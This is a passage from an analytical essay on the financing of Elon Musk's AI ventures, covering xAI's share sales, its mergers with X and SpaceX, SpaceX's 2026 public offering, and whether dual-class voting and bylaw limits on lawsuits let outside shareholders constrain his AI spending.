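The last row is $44 billion minus the other rows. Musk may have put in a few billion more, because he also had to cover fees and Twitter's old debts. Either way, he supplied about half of the price. The co-investors included Ellison, who promised $1 billion, the venture capital firm Sequoia and a Qatari state fund. The largest shareholders to keep their shares were the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his investment company, which together held about $1.9 billion.

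Musk sold about $8.5 billion of Tesla shares in the days after the agreement and said in April that he planned no further sales. He sold another $6.9 billion in August and $7.5 billion more after the purchase closed in October, which brought the year's total to about $23 billion.

Tesla's shares fell by 12% the day after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter, which wiped out about $126 billion of the company's value, roughly fifteen times what he was about to sell. Over 2022 they fell by 65%, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 33%. Higher interest rates and worries about demand for Tesla's cars also hurt the price, and some investors feared that Twitter would take up too much of his time, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from his sales. Still, the 10% discount in the worked example looks mild compared with these falls.

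Musk could probably have paid for Twitter himself by selling more Tesla shares. He used outside money mainly to avoid a risky loan. Within a month of the agreement, he had cut the $12.5 billion loan in half and then dropped it, replacing it with promises of equity, some from co-investors and the rest from himself. Given how far Tesla's shares fell that year, this was a good decision. Someone who can afford a purchase alone may still prefer to share the risk, and a cluster that loses much of its value within five years is a riskier purchase than most.

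### Whether the people who buy the shares gain any power

Musk's fortune is largely an estimate of what outside investors would pay for his shares. SpaceX sold only 4–5% of its stock in the IPO, and Forbes and Bloomberg apply the price set by trading in those shares to Musk's whole holding, without having to find buyers for it. When he spends his fortune on a cluster, he relies on outside investors to value his companies highly and to provide the money for the chips.

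Part of that opinion is about AI. When SpaceX's shares rose by nearly 8% in one day in October, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called them cheap and pointed to future AI products and contracts to rent out computing, as well as progress on its Starship rocket. Musk's fortune grew by about $63 billion that day, more than the estimated cost of both his Memphis sites. If investors lost faith in AI, his fortune would probably shrink just when he needed to sell shares to keep building. Other technology fortunes have the same weakness. Martignoni (2026), in *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026*, reported that falling technology shares had cut the top fortunes by $273 billion in a month.

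Someone who thinks one person can pay alone could reasonably reply that relying on investors in general does not put the owner under any particular investor's power. If Musk sells shares to a million people, none of them can tell him what to do with the money, and anyone who refuses to buy is easy to replace. They are buying shares, not lending him money, and they have no contract with him about the cluster. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so he could sell a great many Class A shares before he lost his majority.

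The Twitter purchase supports this reply. Before the deal closed, buyers of Musk's Tesla shares paid him about $15 billion, more than the banks lent and about twice what the co-investors promised. The banks got a loan contract and the co-investors got a stake in Twitter. The share buyers got no stake in Twitter or rights over it, and most probably never knew they had bought from Musk.

Those buyers could still affect how much he raised. If they had offered less for Tesla shares, he would have had to sell more of them, bring in more partners or give up more of his fortune. The public can therefore limit his spending through the price it is willing to pay for shares, but it can't control what he does with the money. Someone who thinks Musk is training a dangerous model can sell SpaceX shares, but this matters to him only if enough other people sell too, and he couldn't tell from the lower price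 what they wanted him to change.

The reply is weaker for very large sales. The public might not buy $131 billion of shares at an acceptable price, and Musk's banks might then look for a few buyers who could each take billions, such as large asset managers or sovereign wealth funds. These buyers can negotiate, and he could not replace them as easily. But in a sale of existing shares, they would normally negotiate over the price. To get a say over the AI, they would have to ask for an unusual contract, which he could refuse if he was willing to raise less.

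### How Jeff Bezos has paid for his companies

Bezos used his own money for years to build Blue Origin, a rocket company, and said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to do so. A founder can therefore fund an expensive technology company for a long time by selling shares in another company. But at the rate xAI was expanding Colossus 2, a frontier AI company can need as much money in ten days as Blue Origin got from Bezos in a year.

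Bezos has shared the cost of AI with other investors. He is a founder of Prometheus, which is building what it calls an "artificial general engineer" to help design physical products. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the company had $6.2 billion, some of it from him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI* that it raised another $12 billion in June 2026 from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, at a valuation of $41 billion. If all of this was for new shares, the investors got about 29% of the company if the valuation already included their money, or about 23% if it didn't.

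Bezos was worth about $249 billion that month, so $12 billion was less than 5% of his fortune. He could have raised the $12 billion, after tax and a discount, by selling about $17.5 billion of Amazon shares. He may have wanted to limit his losses if the company failed, or to have someone else set the valuation. Either reason would be stronger for a larger project, and $12 billion would buy less than a third of a gigawatt.

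## Who has paid for xAI, and why was it merged into other companies?

People other than Elon Musk have paid for almost all of xAI. Before SpaceX took it over in February 2026, xAI sold about $40.4 billion in shares, and Musk could have bought only a small part of them. Since then, SpaceX has paid for xAI's computing clusters, largely with money from one very large public share offering.

### xAI's five share sales

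Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Over the next three years it sold five series of preferred shares, whose holders have first claim on the proceeds if the company closes or is sold. Each sum in the table is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, both taken from SpaceX's accounts. The valuations are approximate. They and the investors' names come mostly from announcements and press reports.

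| Series | Date | Price per share | Sum | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From late 2023 | $1.00 | $1.0 billion | Not published | X, early backers |
| B | May 2024 | $11.97 | $7.0 billion | $24 billion | Valor, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Prince Alwaleed |
| C | December 2024 | $21.65 | $6.0 billion | $50 billion | BlackRock, Fidelity, state funds from the Gulf, Nvidia, AMD |
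| D | Mid-2025 | $36.56 | $6.4 billion | $113 billion | SpaceX |
| E | Closed January 2026 | $75.46 | $20.0 billion | $250 billion | Valor, Fidelity, state funds from the Gulf, Nvidia, Cisco, Tesla |

xAI had announced only $6 billion for Series B, so it apparently went on selling those shares afterwards. Valor is the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board.

Early investors made large gains. Each xAI share became SpaceX stock worth about $97 at the June 2026 offering price. By then, a dollar invested in Series A had grown to $97, a dollar in Series B to about $8, and a dollar in Series E to $1.28.

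The accounts list the total for each series but not what each buyer paid, so they only set an upper limit on Musk's own contribution. X held a quarter of Series A. If Musk bought all the rest, he paid $750 million, less than 2% of what xAI raised by selling shares. xAI did not name him among the main investors when it announced its later sales. Yet Forbes estimated in early 2025 that he owned about 54% of the company. A founder can still own half of a company after others supply nearly all the money, because he gets his shares at the start, when they cost almost nothing.

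Musk put far more into Twitter, about half of its $44 billion price, but that money became an investment in xAI only when the two companies merged.

### What X, SpaceX and Tesla put in

Three of the investors in the table were companies that Musk ran. X held $250 million of Series A shares at the original price, in line with his 2023 promise that X's investors would own a quarter of xAI. SpaceX bought about $2 billion of Series D, and Tesla bought $2 billion of Series E. Together they supplied about $4.3 billion, or just over a tenth of the total.

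Tesla's investment in xAI was the most contested, since most of Tesla belongs to people other than Musk. Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on the investment in November 2025. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 0.92 billion against, but there were also 0.47 billion abstentions, which counted against the proposal under Tesla's rules, so it failed. Tesla's board still went ahead with the investment in January 2026.

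Tesla's $2 billion bought 26.5 million xAI shares. When SpaceX took over xAI, it exchanged each of these for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and it later split every SpaceX share into five. Tesla ended up with 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, about 0.14% of the company. They were worth $2.56 billion at the offering price, a paper profit of 28% in five months. SpaceX cancelled the xAI shares it held itself at the merger, because exchanging them would have given it shares in itself.

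From the start of 2024 to April 2026, xAI also bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla, half as much as Tesla invested in xAI. The purchases included large batteries for xAI's data centers.

### The merger with X

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, paying entirely in new xAI shares. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt), so X's shareholders received 29% of the combined company.

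xAI gained X's users and data, but very little spare cash. X's revenue was about $2.6 billion in 2024, roughly half of what Twitter earned in its last full year before Musk bought it. In 2023, when the AI segment in SpaceX's accounts was almost entirely X, it earned $1.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off costs. SpaceX, X and xAI together paid $1.7 billion of interest that year, most of it on X's debt. So the merger helped X's credit more than xAI's. X's lenders could now look to a parent company that found it easy to sell shares.

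Musk controlled both xAI and X, and no independent buyer tested the price. Press reports at the time said Morgan Stanley advised both sides and Musk told investors about the merger instead of asking for their approval. The investment firm Fidelity had cut its valuation of its X shares by almost 80% by the summer of 2024, though others were reportedly paying much more for them by early 2025.

If Musk's price for X was too high, X's shareholders gained at the expense of xAI's. For example, if xAI really was worth $80 billion but X's shares were worth only $10 billion, the combined company would be worth $90 billion. X's shareholders would own 29% of it, or $26 billion, so they would gain $16 billion and xAI's shareholders would lose the same amount. Forbes estimated that Musk owned roughly three-quarters of X and 54% of xAI, so he would gain about $12 billion as a shareholder of X and lose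 about $9 billion as a shareholder of xAI. The other shareholders of xAI would lose more than $7 billion.

X's price is easier to defend if it included X's Series A shares, which were worth $9 billion at the price of the next share sale. Without them, X was valued at about $36 billion including debt, still nearly 14 times its yearly revenue. Musk had paid less than nine times revenue for Twitter.

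In the merger with xAI, Musk's co-investors in Twitter received xAI shares worth about as much, by his figures, as they had put in. Any loss on Twitter therefore passed to xAI's other shareholders, who ended up with a smaller percentage of xAI than if the merger had valued Twitter lower. They had little reason to complain afterwards because Series E shares sold at about twice the price of Series D, though that rise could have hidden a bad deal.

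### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, again paying mainly in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Musk said the companies merged because AI computing would have to move into space, where solar power is plentiful, and SpaceX could launch the equipment. But xAI's clusters were on the ground in Memphis, and the merger's immediate effects were financial.

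Merging with SpaceX gave xAI a parent with a profitable satellite internet business and much better credit. Within weeks, SpaceX borrowed $20 billion at 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate and used most of it to repay X and xAI's loans. xAI had been paying 12.5% interest on some of that debt.

The merger also turned some xAI shares into cash. xAI's staff could take $75.46 in cash per share instead of SpaceX stock. SpaceX spent $3.8 billion more on share buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase it links to the merger in its accounts.

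The price was less arbitrary this time, because SpaceX used the $75.46 a share that investors had just paid in Series E. The $250 billion total is roughly the $230 billion that press reports had put on xAI before that sale, plus the $20 billion it raised. SpaceX's own price was more debatable. It had valued its shares at $421 each, or $800 billion in total, when some holders sold in December 2025, but the merger valued them at about $527. At the December price, xAI's shareholders would have received 24% of the combined company instead of 20%, so the higher price favoured SpaceX's shareholders.

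Musk had less to gain from the terms of the SpaceX merger than from those of the X merger, because he owned about 42% of SpaceX and, by Forbes' estimate, about half of xAI. People who owned shares in only one of the two companies had more at stake. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between companies under common control, so it combined their existing book values without estimating again what the companies were worth.

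SpaceX's shareholders took on xAI's losses. In 2025 SpaceX's rockets and satellite internet together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion, but the AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion, leaving an overall operating loss of $2.6 billion. Still, SpaceX's shares were valued at $105 each in the merger, adjusted for the split, and sold to the public at $135 four months later. No one can know whether SpaceX would have done better without xAI.

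### How much of the AI spending SpaceX could cover

SpaceX's accounts combine all three companies for the whole period, including the years when xAI and X were separate. The table compares the cash their operations produced with their capital spending. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are based on half-year totals from the investing app INDmoney.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
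|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Capital spending on AI | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 |
| Other capital spending | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Surplus or gap | +0.1 | −5.4 | −14.0 | −9.1 | −16.0 |

In 2023 the companies could pay for all their capital spending themselves, but in 2025 they were $14 billion short. That year they raised $26.4 billion from new shares and loans, net of repayments and buybacks. This was almost twice the shortfall, and they kept the rest as cash. About $18 billion of the year's financing came from selling xAI's Series D and E shares to outsiders.

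Outside investors and lenders were paying for the AI, although The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes Starlink as the cash machine that funds everything else. The profits did come from Starlink, but it also needs new satellites. In 2025 it earned $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and similar items, and spent $4.2 billion on capital, which left $3.0 billion. The rocket business used up all of that, falling short by $3.2 billion on the same measure. The AI segment fell short by $14.0 billion, which is almost exactly the whole gap in the table.

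From the start of 2023 to June 2026, SpaceX and its predecessors spent $42 billion of capital on AI, close to Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate of $49 billion for the two Memphis sites. SpaceX leases some of its chips, which probably explains part of the difference.

### The public offering

SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion before expenses in its June offering, after the banks exercised their full option to buy more shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The offering was the largest ever until Anthropic's in November, which Parekh (2026) discussed in *SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*.

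SpaceX told investors that it would spend the money on its growth strategy, listing AI computing first, then rockets and launch sites, then satellites, with anything left over for general purposes. It did not say how much would go to each, and it could move spending between its businesses, so someone who bought shares because of Starlink could not prevent the money from being spent on AI computing in Memphis.

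Some of the new shareholders' money may also go toward paying for Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. The $20 billion loan of March 2026 replaced, among other debts, what was left of the bank loans for that purchase. SpaceX promised to put money from an offering toward repaying the $20 billion within six months, unless it had already repaid the loan by borrowing elsewhere.

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in the offering by selling less than 5% of itself, and Musk's share fell by only about two percentage points. If xAI had raised the same amount by selling new shares on its own, at its $250 billion valuation, the buyers would have received about 26% of it, and a founder with half of the shares would have dropped to about 37%. This comparison slightly overstates the merger's advantage, because SpaceX's earlier shareholders had already given up a fifth of the company to get xAI. But Musk held a large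 stake in both companies, so the merger made it possible to fund a huge expansion while diluting him very little.

### Spending after the offering

Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) put SpaceX's cash and easily sold securities at $100 billion. But Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, pointed out that the company had burned $16 billion in the second quarter, twice its revenue for the quarter. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SpaceX's computing capacity, measured by the equipment's rated power, had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year. The AI segment still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

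The venture investor Tunguz compared how much of their capital spending several companies could cover with operating cash. Microsoft could cover 155%, Meta 106%, Alphabet 87% and Amazon 84%. Even CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and borrows heavily, could cover 39%, compared with 12% for SpaceX. SpaceX's rivals with large established businesses could pay for most of their clusters from those businesses' earnings, while SpaceX depended on money it had already raised.

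Investors disliked the second-quarter results, and The Next Web reported that SpaceX's shares fell 11%. But SpaceX had collected their money in June, so they no longer had discretion over how it was used. Resource dependence theory treats such discretion as a condition of power. Capital spending rose again in the third quarter, to $19.6 billion. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that it would reach $35–40 billion in the fourth. That would bring the total for 2026 to $83–88 billion, four times as much as in 2025 and about as much as SpaceX raised in its public offering, the largest share sale up to that time. At the fourth-quarter rate of spending, the money from the offering would last about seven months.

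Earnings also improved greatly in the third quarter. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that revenue reached $14.6 billion. AI brought in $7.6 billion of that, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, and much of the growth came from renting computing to other AI companies, mainly Anthropic. Starlink contributed $2.4 billion of SpaceX's $2.8 billion operating profit, which leaves $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. If rockets lost about $0.6 billion, as they had in each of the two previous quarters, the AI segment earned about $1 billion, its first operating profit of the year.

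The segment can make an operating profit without covering the cost of its own growth. SpaceX's operations produced roughly $5 billion or more in cash, estimated by adding depreciation of at least $2.4 billion, the first-quarter amount, to its operating profit. That is a little over 25% of the quarter's capital spending, far better than 12%, but planned spending is growing faster than the profits.

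### Was xAI too weak to stand alone?

The merger with X is poor evidence that xAI could not have survived by itself, and therefore that frontier AI is too expensive for a company without a rich parent. X brought $12 billion of debt and a shrinking advertising business, and it was X that needed a stronger partner.

The case is better for the merger with SpaceX. xAI's losses were large, and it was borrowing at 12.5%, a rate lenders charge when they see a real chance of not being repaid. In the first half of 2026, the AI segment's capital spending exceeded its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by about $23 billion, more than the whole of Series E. If xAI had stayed separate and kept building at the same speed, it would probably have had to raise another sum of that size by the summer, then more in the autumn.

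However, xAI had just shown that it could raise such sums. Its Series E raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion, at twice the share price of six months earlier, which suggests that investors did not expect it to fail within weeks. Anthropic later held a larger public offering than SpaceX's without a parent company, which shows that a frontier AI company can stay independent. But Anthropic had far more revenue than xAI, so its example does not show that xAI could have done the same.

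xAI's spending in 2026 also doesn't prove that it needed SpaceX, because the takeover allowed xAI to plan to spend that much. With less money it would have built more slowly, perhaps by delaying part of Colossus 2, and might have fallen behind its rivals without collapsing. The evidence suggests that xAI could cover its costs in 2025 with outside money, but probably could not have matched the 2026 pace of spending under SpaceX without giving investors a much larger share of the company.

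### Did Musk escape outside funders?

The other reading is that an owner with several companies can move money between them and so avoid asking outsiders for permission. Musk's companies did move money this way. SpaceX and Tesla bought xAI shares, xAI's shareholders absorbed X, and SpaceX then refinanced the debts of both.

The sums do not support the strong version of this reading. Musk's other companies supplied only about a tenth of what xAI raised by selling shares. Starlink had little money left after funding the rockets. Tesla was a public company, and its shareholders were outsiders too. After the merger, SpaceX's operating cash covered so little of its capital spending that it had to hold a record share sale within five months. Musk became more dependent on outside money throughout this period.

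The mergers did change which outsiders Musk depended on, and what they could refuse. Before 2026, a fund that distrusted xAI could invest in SpaceX alone. Afterwards it had to take both or neither. If most investors valued Starlink and the rockets highly enough, Musk could raise money for AI even from people who thought the AI business was a mistake. The same is true of lenders, who now look at the earnings of the whole company. Combining the companies therefore weakened a check on AI spending, because investors could no longer force xAI to slow down by putting a low price on it separately.

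xAI's outside shareholders did not lose much power to limit how its AI was used when the company was merged, since there is little sign that they ever had any. Their shares carried one vote each, while the founder's carried ten.

Tesla may be next if its proposed merger with SpaceX goes ahead. Musk said in October that this was not certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). Tesla ended 2025 with about $44 billion of cash and investments. Even if it still had all that money, it would cover little more than one quarter of SpaceX's planned capital spending. A merger would help SpaceX more by giving it another established business whose shareholders and lenders would then also be funding AI.

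Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argued that a merger of the two companies would dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's. In any merger paid for in shares, people who held only one of the companies end up with a smaller percentage of a larger company. They lose money only if the price is unfair to their side, and Musk has less reason than they do to care about the price because he holds large stakes in both companies. He controlled both sides when he merged xAI with X and then with SpaceX, but he owns only about a fifth of Tesla, so a merger with Tesla would need the support of shareholders he cannot outvote.

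## Can shareholders overrule a founder who holds most of the votes?

SpaceX's other shareholders cannot outvote Elon Musk. He would lose his majority only after they had bought trillions of dollars of new shares, and even then he would choose most of the board. They can refuse to buy more shares, sell the ones they have and sometimes sue, but none of this lets them decide how SpaceX uses its AI. Tesla's shareholders have more power because Musk has no special shares there.

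### How many votes Musk has

Before SpaceX's public offering, press reports said Musk held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. SpaceX said he would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares, which they did. The final prospectus gives the same two figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

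The difference comes mainly from 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which the table includes. Musk can vote these shares now but will not fully own them unless SpaceX meets certain targets. Without them, he would have held 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes before the offering.

| | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 0.85 billion | 5.22 billion | 53.0 billion | 82.3% |
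| Everyone else | 6.61 billion | 0.48 billion | 11.4 billion | 17.7% |
| Total | 7.46 billion | 5.70 billion | 64.4 billion | 100% |

Musk may never own the restricted shares, but he can vote them before he earns them. They give him 13 billion votes, more than all the other shareholders have together. To earn 1 billion of the shares in full, he needs SpaceX to reach a market value of $7.5 trillion and set up a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 0.3 billion depend on market value and on huge data centers away from Earth.

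He has another 4.77 billion shares without such conditions, so Burleigh's count of 4.76 billion seems to exclude the restricted shares.

### What the votes decide

Class A and Class B shareholders vote together on most matters, but Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Musk has about 92% of the Class B shares and 82% of all votes, so for now he can choose every director. If he lost his overall majority, the separate Class B election would still let him choose most of the board.

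Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. SpaceX's other shareholders therefore can't use the threat of dismissal, which Pfeffer and Salancik saw as outsiders' main source of power.

Class B holders must also approve certain mergers and any change to their own rights. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities linked to them. Class B shares normally convert to Class A shares when other holders sell them, which increases Musk's percentage of the Class B votes. Transfers to family members and some trusts are exempt from this conversion, so the extra votes could outlast him.

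Because one person has most of the votes, SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. It therefore does not need a majority of independent directors on its board, or fully independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. Antonio Gracias sits on SpaceX's pay and nominating committee, although his firm, Valor, leases chips to xAI. The rules are stricter for the audit committee, which reviews dealings with insiders. SpaceX named two members to it before the offering, and both count as independent.

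A SpaceX shareholder who wants a vote on a proposal must have held at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, though one of the company's warnings to investors mentions only the 3%. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes, which means soliciting Musk. If a shareholder met these requirements and proposed that outside experts test SpaceX's AI models before release, Musk could defeat the proposal by 82% to 18% even if every other shareholder voted for it.

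### How much money could come in before Musk lost his majority

Let *M* be Musk's votes and *V* be all votes. Each new Class A share adds one vote to *V* and none to *M*, so after SpaceX sells *N* new shares to other people, Musk keeps his majority as long as:

N < 2M − V

SpaceX's founder holds 53.04 billion of its 64.42 billion votes, so the company could issue 41.7 billion new one-vote shares before the founder's portion fell to half. That is more than three times the 13.2 billion shares that exist. At the offering price of $135, the new shares would raise $5.6 trillion, enough for almost 30 clusters of five gigawatts each. Investors would not buy anywhere near that many shares at that price. But even at a tenth of the price, SpaceX would raise about $560 billion, more than six times its planned capital spending for 2026.

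This calculation uses share counts from the end of March plus the shares sold in the offering, and assumes that Musk neither buys nor sells. He also had options on 350 million more Class B shares, and exercising them would raise the limit to about 45 billion. Google Finance listed 8.09 billion shares in mid-October, apparently counting only Class A. The increase since the offering is less than 2% of the increase needed to reach the limit.

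SpaceX's current charter, the document that sets its basic rules, allows 36.1 billion Class A shares in total, so the company can issue only 28.7 billion more, not 41.7 billion. If it sold all of them to other people, Musk would still have 57% of the votes, and the other shareholders could not raise the limit without him. SpaceX can also issue 10 billion Class C shares, which carry no votes. Selling those at the offering price would bring in $1.35 trillion.

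A very large investor might instead ask for preferred shares. The board can issue up to 2.4 billion and decide how many votes they carry, so it could give one investor real power. But Musk chooses the board, which would presumably agree only if SpaceX badly needed the money and could not get it elsewhere.

### How many shares Musk could sell

Selling his own shares would cost Musk votes faster. When he sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, so he loses ten votes and the total falls by nine. He keeps his majority as long as the number of Class B shares he sells is below:

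(M − V/2) / 5.5

That comes to about 3.8 billion shares. He could sell more in total by first selling all 0.85 billion of his Class A shares, which carry only one vote each, and then 3.63 billion Class B shares. Together, these are 94% of the shares he owns without conditions, and they would be worth $605 billion at the offering price. After the 10% discount and 23.8% tax assumed earlier, he would keep about $415 billion, enough for two five-gigawatt clusters.

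He would then own only about 2% of SpaceX outright, and most of his remaining votes would come from the restricted shares. The table compares this with the other cases and includes the restricted shares in his part of all shares.

| | Musk's part of all shares | Of all votes | Of Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the June 2026 offering | 46% | 82% | 92% |
| SpaceX issues every Class A share its charter allows | 15% | 57% | 92% |
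| SpaceX issues 41.7 billion Class A shares | 11% | 50% | 92% |
| Musk sells 4.48 billion shares, Class A first | 12% | 50% | 77% |
| Musk sells every share he owns without conditions | 10% | 45% | 73% |

In the last row, Musk has sold every share he can and still elects most of the directors. He is very unlikely to sell that much, because his lock-up runs until June 2027, the sale would probably make the price collapse, and he would lose the restricted shares if he left the company. But the table shows how little of SpaceX he needs to own to control it. In the Harbour example, a founder needed more than one eleventh of the shares to keep a majority. Musk needs an even smaller stake of his own, because he can vote shares he has not yet earned.

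Borrowing is less attractive for him than for most founders. Pledging a Class B share as collateral also turns it into a Class A share, unless one of the charter's exceptions applies. A large loan could therefore reduce his votes even if he repaid it on time.

### Taking Musk to court

A shareholder who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue him. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors have harmed it, and any money recovered goes to the company. In a direct suit, shareholders claim for their own losses, for example because the company misled them when they bought their shares.

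SpaceX lets a shareholder or group bring a derivative suit only if they hold at least 3% of its shares, or about 395 million shares worth $53 billion at the offering price. Tully (2026) wrote in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* that probably only Musk owned enough. But Valor's funds held 503 million shares, or 3.8%. Gracias runs Valor, though, and would be one of the directors it was suing. No other holder appears to have had 3% before the offering, because SpaceX had to list everyone with more than 5% of either class, and 395 million shares would have exceeded that threshold. Several big funds could combine their holdings to reach 3%.

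Direct suits have no such minimum, but SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions, in which one case covers everyone with the same complaint. Suppose false statements by SpaceX cost a million small investors $2,000 each. Many law firms would take a class action over the combined $2 billion loss for a share of the winnings. Without a class action, each investor would have to spend far more than $2,000 to recover $2,000, so hardly anyone would sue.

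These rules send most disputes to the Texas Business Court first. If a court finally rules that a dispute does not have to go there, the fallback is arbitration, where private arbitrators decide instead of a judge. But critics, including several public pension officials according to Tully, have often described the rules as sending all disputes to arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, argued that the ban on class actions may matter more than arbitration, because it applies wherever the case is heard. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury.

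Nobody knows yet how many of these rules courts will uphold. Few courts have considered a ban on class actions that is separate from an arbitration agreement, and their rulings conflict. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain someone would challenge the rules, and thought SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. SpaceX seems to have expected this problem. If more than three similar claims go to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait until the first is over. The 3% rule looks safer, since a federal court has upheld a similar one at another Texas company.

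Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on good information. To win, a shareholder who gets into court must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A bad decision about AI would not be enough, even if it were very expensive.

### Should a founder have this much power?

Some large investors objected before the shares went on sale. On 13 May 2026 the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, who together oversee more than $1 trillion, wrote to Musk and two other executives. They called SpaceX's rules the most favourable to management that any company of its size had brought to American markets, and pointed out that Musk could be removed only if he voted for it. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that regulators and exchanges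 would never have accepted such terms from a smaller company. The activist SOC Investment Group also warned investors about SpaceX's governance and valuation, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*.

A week later, the registration statement included every rule that the pension officials had criticised, and SpaceX still sold all the shares it offered. The objectors had discretion because they had not yet paid, but they did not meet another condition of resource dependence theory because SpaceX had plenty of other buyers.

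The best-known academic case against such arrangements is *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel. They accepted that a founder's control may be good for a young company, but argued that the benefits shrink as the founder ages or the business changes. The drawbacks also tend to grow, because a founder who keeps control while selling shares bears less and less of the loss from bad decisions.

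Founders may also keep control after it becomes harmful. Suppose ending Musk's extra votes would make SpaceX worth $100 billion more. With 46% of the shares, he would gain $46 billion. If control is worth $60 billion to him, he will keep it, even though the shareholders as a whole would be better off if he gave it up. With 12% of the shares, he would gain only $12 billion and have even less reason to give it up.

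Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. This could be far too slow for frontier AI, though it might work well for a newspaper or a carmaker. A ten-year limit starting at SpaceX's offering would leave Musk in control until 2036.

Defenders of two-class shares reply that nobody had to buy them. Musk's percentage of the votes was on the cover of the prospectus, and anyone who disliked it could offer less or stay away. If the rules made SpaceX less valuable, Musk, as its largest shareholder, would lose money too. This is a fairly good answer to investors who complain about losing money, though funds that track a stock index may have to buy whatever is in it. It doesn't adequately address concerns about how SpaceX uses its AI, because most of the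 people a dangerous model could hurt never agreed to those terms.

The other defence is that founders need freedom to finish long projects. SpaceX's AI spending partly supports this. Investors sold the shares in August because of the cost of the clusters, but AI revenue almost tripled in the next quarter. A chief executive who feared for his job might have cut the spending too early. But one good quarter isn't enough to show whether the clusters were a wise investment, and the same freedom would protect a founder who was wrong. Bebchuk and Kastiel could also accept this defence for a ten-year project and still object to control with no end date.

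### What shareholders can still do

Shareholders can refuse to buy new shares, or offer less for them. This limits Musk's spending more than his control. If SpaceX raised $100 billion at $135 a share, his voting power would fall from 82.3% to 81.4%. If the share price halved before the sale, his voting power would fall to 80.5%. Such a collapse in investors' confidence would reduce his voting power by less than one extra percentage point, though it would make him poorer and might put off the banks that organise share sales.

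Shareholders can also sell their shares. By early August, SpaceX's shares had fallen about 50% from their June peak, according to Fortune (2026), which mentioned investors' worries about capital spending. SpaceX kept increasing its spending anyway. The fall was also hard to interpret. Insiders would soon be free to sell more than 900 million shares, more than doubling the number available to trade (Condon 2026), so some investors may have sold only because they expected others to.

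As a public company, SpaceX must publish its accounts every quarter and disclose large dealings with insiders, whereas xAI's private investors could give up their right to such information by contract. SpaceX's prospectus revealed, for example, that xAI had agreed to make about $20 billion in lease payments to Valor. Disclosure does not stop such deals, but it gives journalists, regulators and other shareholders information they can act on.

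American securities law also applies, whatever SpaceX's bylaws require. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces it, is not bound by the rules on arbitration and class actions because it is not a shareholder. If SpaceX lied to investors about the safety of an AI model, the SEC could take it to court. This limits what SpaceX can tell investors, but only indirectly limits how it uses its AI, since a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous plan could still carry it out.

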